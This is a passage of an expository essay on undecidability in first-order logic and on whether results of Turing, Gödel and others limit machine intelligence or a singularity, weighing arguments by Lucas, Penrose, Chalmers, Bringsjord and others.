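Suppose a formula's only predicates are three one-place predicates, such as "is Greek", "is mortal" and "is wise". Objects can then differ only in which of the three apply to them, so there are at most eight kinds of object. Two objects of the same kind are interchangeable, so a machine needs to check only interpretations with up to eight objects. With k predicates, the limit is 2ᵏ objects. This is finite but soon becomes impractical, since 30 predicates allow more than a billion kinds of object.

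Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel published a method for the second class in 1928. It applies when the formula's negation can be written with all its quantifiers at the front, every ∃ before every ∀, and no function symbols. The sentence "If there is someone whom everybody admires, then everybody admires someone" is an example. Its negation is

∃y ∃x ∀z ∀w (A(z, y) & ¬A(x, w)),

which means that there is a person y whom everybody admires and a person x who admires nobody. If this were true of some group, however large, we could keep x and y and send everyone else away. A statement about everybody stays true when there are fewer people, so the negation would also be true of a group of at most two. There are 2 possible patterns of admiration for one person and 16 for two people. In each of these 18 cases the negation is false, because x would have to both admire y and not admire y. The original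 sentence is therefore valid.

Formulas in the two-variable class may use only the variables x and y, but may reuse them. "Everybody admires someone who admires someone" belongs to the class because it can be written by reusing x: ∀x ∃y (A(x, y) & ∃x A(y, x)). Here too, a formula that is true under some interpretation is true under a finite one, and a machine can compute from the formula how large that interpretation needs to be. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) describes this class as one of several decidable generalisations of modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly".

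*On the Classical Decision Problem* (Gurevich, 1990) completely classifies which classes of formulas, defined by the order of their quantifiers, have a decidable satisfiability problem when equality and function symbols are excluded. To test validity instead, one applies the classification to the formula's negation. There are only two minimal undecidable patterns, ∀∃∀ and ∀∀∀∃. A class is undecidable if its formulas can contain either pattern, even with other quantifiers in between, and decidable otherwise.

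Gödel misjudged the border between decidable and undecidable classes of formulas. He had found a decision method for formulas that begin with any number of ∃, continue with two ∀ and end with any number of ∃, and he wrote that it should also work for formulas with an equals sign. In 1984 Warren Goldfarb proved that it does not, because with equality even the pattern ∀∀∃ is undecidable. Gurevich shows that there is also no general algorithm for determining, from a finite list of axioms, whether the problem of deciding what follows from them is decidable.

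### A formula that is true only in infinite structures

In the three classes above, a machine can decide validity because it only has to consider finite interpretations up to a certain size. This doesn't work for all formulas, because some are true only of infinitely many objects. Cohen (2006), in *Properties of Relations and Infinite Domains*, works through a famous example. Let R(x, y) mean that y is taller than x, and consider three statements:

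- ∀x ¬R(x, x): nobody is taller than themselves.
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (R(x, y) & R(y, z) → R(x, z)): if y is taller than x and z is taller than y, then z is taller than x.
- ∀x ∃y R(x, y): for everybody, there is someone taller.

These three statements cannot all be true of a finite group. If you start with any person and keep moving to someone taller, you eventually return to a person you have already visited. By the second statement, that person is taller than themselves, which contradicts the first. But all three are true of the positive whole numbers if R(x, y) means "x is less than y", since there is always a larger number.

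Joining the three statements with "and" gives a single statement, D. A machine could try to find out whether D is satisfiable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof that D is false under every interpretation. The other goes through all interpretations with one object, then all those with two, and so on, looking for one that makes D true. Success in either search would settle the question, but both run for ever. No such proof exists, because D is true of the whole numbers, and no finite interpretation makes D true.

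A person who thinks of the whole numbers can settle the question in seconds. These two searches cannot, but a programmer can add a third that looks for infinite structures with a finite description, so the example does not show that human insight can get past a barrier that stops machines. Elad and Shoham (2026), in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property*, describe such structures with formulas about the integers that use only addition and order, which a machine can decide. If R(x, y) is described as "x < y", D becomes a statement about the integers, and the machine can check that it is true. They also proved that in certain classes of formulas, every satisfiable formula is true in some structure with such a description. This makes these classes decidable even though some of their formulas are true only in infinite structures.

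A theorem prover can sometimes reach the same result without looking for a structure. It draws consequences from its assumptions until no new ones that matter appear. If it has found no contradiction by then, and its method always finds one when one exists, the assumptions are satisfiable. In *Case Study*, Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) report 196 algebra problems that a prover settled this way, although no finite counterexample exists for them.

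Adding more searches can never cover every formula. If a machine could list all the formulas that, like D, are satisfiable but only in infinite structures, it could run that list alongside the two original searches. Every formula would then turn up in one of the three, and the Entscheidungsproblem would be solved. So any fixed mechanical method for recognising such formulas misses some of them, whether a machine or a person carries it out.

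### Why every finite list is decidable

The theorem places no limit on finite lists of formulas. For any finite list there is a table of the right answers, even if nobody knows what it contains, and a machine that looks up answers in this table decides the list. In 1990 Gurevich used the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, which is false exactly if a certain first-order formula is valid. Either a program that always prints "valid" or one that always prints "not valid" gave the right answer for this formula, but in 1990 nobody knew which. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, established that it was the second.

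So there is no formula that every machine gets wrong. A single machine could also correctly decide every formula of up to a million symbols from a fixed alphabet, since there are only finitely many of them. A table of the answers would be far too large to write down, but the number of valid formulas among them could replace it. Given this number, a machine could search for proofs until it had found that many valid formulas, then classify the rest as not valid.

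*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) applies the same idea to the halting problem. In a sufficiently economical programming language, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt is itself about n bits long, and no program much shorter than that can compute it, even if it is given n. A program that decides which programs of up to n bits halt must therefore be at least about n bits long. So any given program can do this only up to some value of n, though a longer program can reach a higher value.

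None of this gives engineers a practical method. No machine can compute the required number for every n, and even given the number, the search can take longer than any computable function of n. A right answer may also be impossible to justify. For any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list, some invalid formulas cannot be proved invalid from those axioms. Otherwise a machine could decide every formula by searching for a proof that it is valid or a proof that it is invalid.

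Turing was fairly relaxed about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a letter of about 1940 in which he told the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman that different machines allow different sets of proofs, and that choosing a suitable machine brings what is provable closer to what is true. He rejected the idea that mathematicians should commit to one machine and accept that some problems would never be answered.

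### Walsh's argument

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave six arguments against the singularity. The last, which he called the "computational complexity" argument, uses undecidability. As long as AI runs on traditional computers, he wrote, "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". He did not name the Entscheidungsproblem or the halting problem, and the argument works equally well with either.

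The quoted statement is correct. Walsh combined it with a different point, about problems that machines can decide but only slowly. If each additional step in a plan doubles the work of finding the best plan, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more steps in the same time. If the work grows faster than exponentially, even exponential growth in computing power will not keep up. This point is about running time, so it would hold even if every problem were decidable.

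Walsh added the caveat that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, whereas much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that often work on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He answered that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problems well, or even approximately. When Walsh republished the paper in *AI Magazine* in 2017, he kept both the argument and the caveat.

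In both versions of his paper, Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and argued only that it would not lead to runaway exponential growth. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to any fundamental limit, but little reason to think that such limits are far above it. Someone who cites his sentence about undecidable problems as proof that machines cannot surpass people is therefore making a claim that he rejected.

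### Yampolskiy's reply and the distance to the ceiling

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had made a similar argument in 2015, citing Turing's 1936 paper for the claim that some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he went through Walsh's six arguments and was less convinced by this one. He agreed that undecidable problems will remain undecidable, but replied that a system does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and that plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

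This reply fits Chalmers's definitions of AI+ and AI++, which compare machines with people and do not require a machine to decide every formula.

Turing's theorem itself supports the point about solvable problems. Because there is no computable limit on how long the search for a proof can take, even a very good prover will leave valid formulas that it could reach only with more speed or better methods. A 1950s computer with unlimited tape and time would eventually confirm every valid formula by trying every possible proof in order, and the best prover anyone could build could do no better in the end. The best prover would still be enormously faster, and what a machine can do in an hour or a year is much closer to what people mean by intelligence than what it can do given unlimited time.

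Yampolskiy also suggested that most limits from complexity theory would disappear with other kinds of computing, such as quantum computing or hypercomputation. This part of his reply is weaker, but his main reply does not depend on either kind. Quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones at certain tasks, but they cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't, and hypercomputation remains hypothetical.

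A sceptic who argues that machines cannot go far beyond us because there are things no machine can do also needs the premise that people are already close to the limit. Undecidability theorems contain no information about how close people are. Similarly, the speed of light limits both walkers and aircraft, but we can't infer from it how much faster an aircraft can go than a walker. Undecidability also gives people no advantage over machines unless human minds can do something that no Turing machine can, which would need a separate argument.

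It is also hard to find a test of intelligence that would reveal this limit. If an exam had 1,000 formulas, and the best logician in the world could settle 200 of them in a year, Turing's theorem would not rule out a machine that got all 1,000 right, because every finite list is decidable. The same is true of any other exam, and of all the yes-or-no questions that scientists will ask in the next century. The theorem does rule out a machine that can answer every mathematical question, as Hilbert and Ackermann had hoped. A singularity that produced such a machine would be impossible, but Good and Chalmers did not predict that kind of singularity.

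Walsh's point about running time is a better objection to an intelligence explosion, because it concerns the rate of growth. If each improvement in AI is much harder to find than the one before, more intelligent designers may still make slower progress. Like Chalmers, Walsh notes that intelligence would level off if each generation's gain were half the previous one. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains need not lead to a plateau, since the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. But that sum takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, so intelligence that grew this way would have no limit but would increase far too slowly to count as an explosion.

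## The claim that human minds can do what Turing machines cannot

Undecidability can distinguish people from machines only if the limits on Turing machines do not apply to people, and several philosophers and scientists have argued that they do not. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Selmer Bringsjord argues mainly from functions that no Turing machine can compute.

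### Turing's "mathematical objection"

Turing discussed the argument before any of them, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers, and then replied to a series of objections. One, which he called the mathematical objection, starts from the theorems of Gödel, Church and Turing. He used his own theorem because it refers directly to machines.

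Turing's example of a question that a machine can fail to answer correctly is whether some other machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. Let M be a machine that answers questions, and let X be a machine that first asks M, "Will X ever answer 'yes'?" If M says "no", X answers "yes" to the next question it gets, and if M says "yes", X never answers "yes" to anything. M therefore either answers wrongly or never replies. Anyone who understands how X works can see in advance that any reply from M will be wrong, and the objection is that the human intellect has no such weakness.

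Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of the limits that apply to machines. He admitted that people feel superior when they catch a machine giving a wrong answer, but he didn't think this very important, because people often give wrong answers too. They have also triumphed over only one machine, and another may answer the same question correctly. Even if some people are cleverer than a given machine, other machines may be cleverer still.

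Turing had made a related point in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* quotes him as saying: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." His theorem does not rule out machines that sometimes make mistakes or fail to answer, as people do. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem can be written in a few lines, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it never halts.

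### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, tried to supply the proof that Turing had found missing. His argument has five steps:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F. The machine's built-in assumptions are the axioms of F, and its operations are the rules of inference.
2. If F includes simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in F". Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F.
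3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G. If it did, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G.
4. G is therefore true, since it correctly states that it is unprovable. A person who follows this reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have its own Gödel sentence. Even if the engineer added a rule that produces one Gödel sentence after another, the machine would still correspond to a formal system and so have a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which his opponent must first specify a definite machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

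Lucas answers Turing's remark about a triumph over only one machine by saying that he claims minds differ from machines, not that they are better. He accepts that a machine may outdo the human mind in nearly every respect, and calls the question it cannot answer a "rather niggling, even trivial, question". So even if his argument is sound, a machine could far surpass people in science, engineering and almost all of mathematics, which is enough for what Chalmers calls AI+.

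Lucas did not rule out artificial minds either. He thought that a sufficiently complex construction might begin to have a mind of its own, but that it would then no longer count as a machine, because nobody could predict its behavior from its parts and their initial state. A program on an ordinary computer cannot meet this condition, since its operation always follows from its instructions and input. If Lucas were right, engineers would need some other kind of device to reproduce everything a mind can do.

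In the retrospective paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained why he hadn't used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. Gödel's theorem gives a particular sentence that people can recognise as true. Turing's shows that a computer cannot do certain things, but Lucas conceded that it is less obvious that a mind could do them. A sceptic who cites only the halting problem or the Entscheidungsproblem therefore can't simply reuse Lucas's argument.

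### Whether people can know that they are consistent

The weak point is step 4. Gödel proved that if F is consistent, then G is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional statement too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. To outdo the machine, a person must therefore know that F is consistent. LaForte, Hayes and Ford made the same objection in 1998, according to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*.

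Nearly all mathematicians are confident that a small system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent. But a system that captured all of a person's reasoning might be as complex as a brain, and Chalmers sees no reason to believe that anyone could tell whether it was consistent.

Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to contain a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. A mathematician who trusted naive set theory and followed Lucas's method would have concluded that a false sentence was true.

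Lucas anticipated the objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. Someone who reasoned with an inconsistent system would be prepared to assert anything, whereas people withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict. He also argued that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, so a mind may rely on informal arguments, and that people can resolve not to tolerate contradictions.

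These answers are not enough to support the argument. Resolving to correct contradictions does not show that none remain undiscovered. It also doesn't distinguish people from machines, because a program can adopt new axioms provisionally and drop those that lead to a contradiction. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed such a machine. Lucas replied that if it follows definite rules, it has a Gödel sentence too. But again, he can assert this sentence only if he knows that the machine's rules do not lead to contradictions.

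In 1962, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the symmetry between people and machines with a sentence stating that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Everyone else can see that it is true, but that does not show that they have a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

I. J. Good, who had forecast the intelligence explosion, disputed the claim that Lucas can defeat every machine. Lucas's retrospective quotes Good's argument that Lucas would have to prove that he can always find the next improvement, and that such a proof could be used to design a machine that does the same. The philosopher Judson Webb similarly argued that if a reliable method can find each machine's weakness, a machine can follow that method.

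This dispute leads to infinite ordinals, numbers that continue the count 1, 2, 3, … past infinity. They serve as labels for longer and longer sequences of Gödel sentences. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no machine can produce names for all the ordinals needed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter inferred that people would eventually run out of names too. Lucas replied that this assumes people have the same limits as machines, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but his opponents need only the possibility that people share the limit, because Lucas has to prove that they don't.

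Lucas also considers the objection that human lives are finite, so a machine could reproduce everything a person said and did once that person is dead. He accepts this but answers that a mind is a matter of what someone could still do. That may be a reasonable view of minds, but a forecast about machine intelligence concerns what machines and people achieve in a finite time.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. As the logician Roman Kossak puts it, either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind, or "there are absolutely undecidable problems", meaning problems that people could never solve. Lucas's argument supports only this either-or conclusion without the assumption that no such problems exist.

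### Penrose's arguments of 1989 and 1994

Penrose published a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Chalmers, in *Computing the thinkable*, describes the book's main thesis as the claim that mental processes might be nonalgorithmic. Penrose considered whether mathematicians might follow an algorithm too complicated for them to recognise as valid. He rejected this possibility, arguing that mathematics consists of steps that people can check and find obvious.

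He returned to the subject in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he also stated the argument in terms of computations that never stop, which brings it closer to Turing's theorem. The book contains two different arguments. In Chalmers's reconstruction, one of them runs as follows:

1. We know that our mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths.
2. We know that the formal system F captures this reasoning.
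3. So we know that F is sound, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so F does not capture our reasoning after all.

Chalmers disputes step 2. If a person's reasoning is equivalent to F, the person can't find this out by introspection. Brain scientists might discover it, but they would be using evidence from outside F, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a system learning of its own consistency from outside evidence.

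Penrose also argued that we could recognise F as sound without knowing that it is ours, because F consists of axioms and rules, and we would surely find our own axioms true and our own rules valid. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that give the same results, but one of these rules may be as complicated as the whole program, and nobody could tell by inspection that such a rule was valid.

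Chalmers considers Penrose's other argument much better, although most commentators missed it because it comes late in a long chapter. It does not require anyone to examine F at all:

1. Suppose that a mathematician knows that F captures her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F is sound. The larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "F captures my reasoning", must be sound as well.
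3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But she is now equivalent to F′, because she reasons as F does and also knows that F captures her reasoning. She both can and cannot establish the sentence, so the supposition is false.

Strictly, this shows only that she cannot *know* that F captures her reasoning. That would still be striking, because scientists could then never discover which program a human mind runs.

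With help from the computer scientist Daryl McCullough, Chalmers traced the contradiction to a different assumption, that the mathematician knows with certainty that her own reasoning is sound. This assumption leads to a contradiction without any mention of machines. Let Ruth be a reasoner of any kind who knows basic arithmetic, and assume the following about her:

- If Ruth can establish something, she can also establish that she believes it.
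- She knows that she can draw simple inferences: if she believes A and believes "if A, then B", she believes B.
- She knows that if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- She is certain that her beliefs do not contradict each other.

Gödel's method produces a sentence S that is equivalent to "Ruth does not believe S". Ruth can now reason as follows:

1. If I believed S, I would also believe "I do not believe S", because that follows from S.
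2. I would also believe "I believe S", because I believe that I have the beliefs I have.
3. My beliefs would then contradict each other. I am certain that they don't, so I do not believe S.
4. But "I do not believe S" is equivalent to S. I have just established S, so I believe it.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The argument does not require Ruth to be a computer, so a mind that used nonalgorithmic quantum processes would face the same problem. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot be certain of it. This removes a premise from Penrose's two arguments and from Lucas's.

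In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds a related fault, which is that Penrose's reasoning seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, one that applies even to sentences about truth itself. That notion produces contradictions on its own, as with the sentence "this sentence is not true". According to Shapiro, one of the usual ways to restrict it makes Penrose's argument invalid, and the alternative relies on further assumptions.

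The article *Penrose–Lucas argument* reports that experts generally agree the argument fails, although they attack different parts of it. Lucas took this disagreement as a sign that he was "not entirely wrong", since each critic seemed to accept the points that the others rejected. But an argument can have several faults, and many of the objections raise the same question of how people could know that their own reasoning is consistent.

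### Bringsjord's case that people hypercompute

Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, accepts Penrose's conclusion but rejects his argument for it, and in 2000 he and Hong Xiao published a refutation. In *Superminds* (2003), Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen defended the view that people use hypercomputation, so that human minds are in effect super-Turing machines.

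In the short conference paper *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord (2009) divides the evidence into empirical and abstract kinds. The empirical evidence starts from René Descartes's prediction that no machine would ever use language as people do or act sensibly in all the situations of life. Bringsjord wrote that the prediction still stood, but his claim is about the machines of 2009, and later machines can overturn it.

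Bringsjord also appeals to what mathematicians do. They define functions that no Turing machine can compute, prove theorems about them and design hypothetical machines that would compute them. He argues that the notations they use for this have no direct equivalent in the languages Turing machines are restricted to.

Reasoning about an uncomputable function is different from computing it. Turing proved that no machine can decide which formulas are provable, but he couldn't decide it for every formula himself. Computers can also handle this kind of reasoning, since they can check the Saarland group's proofs that first-order logic is undecidable. Each proof is about an uncomputable problem, but it is a finite string of symbols in which every step follows by a fixed rule.

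One of Bringsjord's own examples is the "trial-and-error machine" that Putnam and Mark Gold described in 1965, which may change its answer a finite number of times before settling on the right one. The display that reads "not valid" until a search finds a proof is one such machine, and an ordinary computer can run it. It goes beyond Turing's limit only if we count its last answer as its output, even though nobody can generally tell which answer is the last. People who revise their opinions and eventually get things right may be doing no more than this.

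In 2004 Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas argued that human minds are not Turing machines, because it is mathematically possible that human minds hypercompute and no Turing machine could possibly do so. The reasoning is valid, but someone who thinks that minds are Turing machines will reject the first premise. It may be possible for *some* mind to hypercompute without being possible for ours.

Two years later Bringsjord and seven colleagues based another argument on the busy beaver problem. Consider all Turing machines with n states that use only blanks and 1s, and start each one on a blank tape. Some never halt. Among those that do, the largest number of 1s that any of them leaves on the tape is called Σ(n). No machine can compute Σ(n) for every n, because anyone who wants to find it must first determine which of the n-state machines halt. In outline, the argument is:

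1. Researchers have determined Σ(n) for the first few values of n.
2. If people can determine Σ(n), they can eventually determine Σ(n + 1).
3. So, given enough time, people can determine Σ(n) for every n.
4. No Turing machine can do this, so people are not Turing machines.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. The known values don't support that step, because there are only finitely many of them and a Turing machine can produce any finite list. Each value may also require new mathematical ideas, and nothing guarantees that people will always find them. The argument was meant to be formidable rather than conclusive, and step 2 comes close to assuming that people don't have the kind of limit that machines have.

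In *Will AI Succeed?*, one half of a debate with Bringsjord, the computer scientist Rapaport (2022) holds that only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, because computability is a mathematical question. No such argument has won the general acceptance that the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable has. Rapaport concludes only that no known logical or mathematical result prevents AI from succeeding, not that it will succeed. The lack of an accepted proof also leaves open whether human minds are computable.

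### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a sceptical conclusion without using Gödel's or Turing's theorem. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in steps, which come down to these:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer intelligence at the human level is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
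3. Emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in this way.
5. So machines with human-level intelligence are impossible, and so is the singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to the unsolvability of the halting problem. But that proof covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of yet, and Rapaport finds nothing comparable in their book. Most of it examines existing methods and explains why they fail, and several key sentences refer to "existing" mathematics or to "any known type" of model. To exclude future methods, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

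He also disputes that complex systems are beyond mathematics. In one of the books that Landgrebe and Smith cite on the subject, Stefan Thurner and colleagues call complex systems "algorithmic" and say they can be understood.

Step 2 is weaker still, because an engineer who wants a machine as intelligent as a person does not need to copy any particular brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces a process in detail, from simulation, which only has to give the same results. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model will diverge exponentially from the real system. That divergence matters for predicting what a particular person will say, but not for building a machine that says something equally sensible.

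Turing had answered a similar objection in 1950, that a digital computer couldn't imitate the nervous system because the nervous system is continuous and the computer moves in discrete steps. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. A digital computer cannot predict exactly the analyser's answer for π, but it can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

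Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport replies that they require perfection, though people also misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies. Current chatbots hold long conversations on almost any subject without an exact model of anyone's brain, so much of what people do with language evidently doesn't require perfect modelling.

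### A theorem about systems that people trust

A recent theorem, presented at the FORC 2026 conference, seems at first to revive Lucas's claim in a rigorous form. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that either answer a question or reply "don't know". They define three properties:

- **Accuracy:** whenever the system gives an answer, the answer is right.
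- **Trust:** a group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on testing, and it may be mistaken.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a case, the system also has some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. Their main example is the task of checking whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. For any AI system A, they construct a program that they call Gödel_program. Its input is a program P together with a record T of everything A did in some run, and it works like this:

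1. Check whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P is well-behaved.
2. If it isn't, stop.
3. If it is, run P on the input (P, T) and give a different output from P's.

If A is accurate, Gödel_program always halts. It runs P only after confirming that A has classified P as well-behaved, and in that case P halts.

But A cannot answer that Gödel_program is well-behaved. If it did, someone could run Gödel_program with its own code and the record of A's run as input. At step 3 it would run itself on the same input, reach step 3 again, and continue forever. Gödel_program would then not be well-behaved, and A would have been wrong. An accurate A must therefore give no answer, although anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program is well-behaved.

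The human proof uses the premise that A is accurate. Without this premise, a person can prove only that *if* A is accurate, the program is well-behaved, which has the same conditional form as Gödel's theorem. Given the premise, a second AI system, B, can produce the same short proof. The theorem thus separates A from any person or machine that accepts this premise, rather than separating people from machines.

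A cannot settle the question by assuming its own accuracy. If it concluded from that assumption that Gödel_program is well-behaved, that answer would make A inaccurate, much as Ruth's certainty about her own beliefs leads her into a contradiction. If a person's reasoning followed some program, the same construction would produce a case on which that person, if accurate, would have to abstain.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system, and that this distinguishes their work from that of Lucas and Penrose. They also note that developers could train a new version of A to handle the old Gödel_program, but the new version would have its own Gödel_program.

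Another of their results concerns a decidable problem: whether a program halts within T steps, which can always be settled by running it for T steps. Yet for any accurate and trusted system, there is a program that people can prove, with a very short proof, does not halt within T steps, while the system must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. The person's advantage here is speed, and it again comes from assuming that the system is accurate.

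The definition of human-level reasoning is also much stricter than the one in the argument for a singularity. A system fails to meet it if a person can provably solve even one case that the system never can, no matter how many other cases the system handles better than any human. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Turing's remark about infallibility suggests that a system might avoid this limit if it is allowed some mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan tested one version of this idea by requiring the system's probabilities to be right only to within 0.25. They proved that if the system always finishes, it still always abstains on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99. Programmers would have to build that program around the system itself, as they would Gödel_program, and a different system could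 handle it.

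## Bringsjord's argument that ordinary computers cannot create superintelligence

Bringsjord's *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012) makes the most direct use of Turing's limit against the singularity. It was one of 26 contributions to a journal symposium on Chalmers's 2010 paper. According to Chalmers's reply to the symposium, Bringsjord sorts machines by what they can compute. Class M2 contains Turing-level machines, including every ordinary computer, and class M3 contains super-Turing machines, which could, for example, solve the halting problem.

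Chalmers summarises Bringsjord's main argument in a single sentence. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Ordinary AI is in M2.
2. A machine in M2 can never create a machine in M3.
3. AI++ would have to be in M3.
4. So a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI never reaches AI++, and one of Chalmers's premises is false.

The conclusion does not follow without step 3, which Chalmers identifies as the assumption behind the argument. Bringsjord's second argument is that people are in M3 while AI is restricted to M2, so AI can never reach even the human level.

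Any undecidable problem can mark the border between M2 and M3, so the Entscheidungsproblem would serve as well as the halting problem. Bringsjord and his co-authors tend to refer to the border itself, which they call the "Turing Limit". He and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu mention the Entscheidungsproblem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, but only as one of the problems that led to computer science. Elsewhere in the entry, they treat the undecidability of first-order logic as a practical obstacle that programmers can sometimes avoid. For example, if only three objects a, b and c exist, "everything has property F" means the same as "a has F, b has F and c has F", and a machine can decide these simpler formulas.

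### A program that writes programs

The mathematical core of step 2 has a short proof. Suppose that a program P prints another program, Q, and that Q solves the Entscheidungsproblem. Then a third program, R, could do the following with any formula:

1. Run P until it has printed Q.
2. Run Q on the formula, in the way that Turing's universal machine runs other machines, and give Q's answer.

R is an ordinary program that would also solve the Entscheidungsproblem. Turing proved that no program can solve it, so P cannot print such a Q.

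This proof is longer than necessary for a single generation, because Q is itself an ordinary program and Turing's theorem applies to it directly. But the same method also covers an endless series of programs in which P₁ writes P₂, P₂ writes P₃, and so on. If each program, given any formula, either answers correctly or outputs "don't know" in finite time, later programs may settle far more formulas than earlier ones, but there must be a formula that none of them settles. Otherwise R could solve the Entscheidungsproblem by running P₁, P₂, P₃ and so forth on each formula until one of them settled it.

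Bringsjord gave an informal version of this reasoning in a podcast interview, Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), and called the singularity a "mathematical impossibility". He argued that theorems about limits on machines' abilities would be meaningless if machines could get past those limits by building more powerful machines and taking credit for them. R takes credit for Q in this way, so his point is correct as far as it goes.

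The proof assumes that everything in the series develops from the first program. The programs may receive data from outside, but only data that some program could have generated.

### What it means to create a machine

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu state more generally in the encyclopedia entry that a machine at one level cannot create a machine at a higher level. Their example is that a linear-bounded automaton can't create a Turing machine. A linear-bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can use only the stretch of tape on which its input is written. They add that the idea of one class of machines creating a more powerful class "is not a transparent one", and that neither Good nor Chalmers defines it rigorously.

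Their own example shows why a definition matters. A linear-bounded automaton can print the complete table of a universal Turing machine if its input is long enough, since the table is a finite string of symbols. Every real computer has finite memory and so is less powerful than a Turing machine, yet any of them can print Turing's 1936 paper, which includes the table. But the automaton cannot run the table on every input, because it doesn't have enough tape. Someone with an unlimited supply of tape could follow the printed table and build the more powerful machine, whose extra power would come from the tape rather than the instructions.

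One of Chalmers's replies to the main argument is that M2 and M3 may be related in the same way. He points out that computability theory excludes only a very limited kind of creation, in which an AI uses only its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains noncomputational processes, an AI might observe and manipulate them. Its outputs would all be computable, but they could direct the assembly of a super-Turing machine from physical parts.

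This reply is sound if such processes exist. The instructions for building a machine are a finite text, and for any finite text there is a program that prints it. So if anyone could build a super-Turing machine by following instructions, no theorem prevents an ordinary computer from printing them and sending them to a factory. Finding the right instructions would be a problem in physics and engineering, and Turing's theorem does not imply that an AI would be worse at it than people are.

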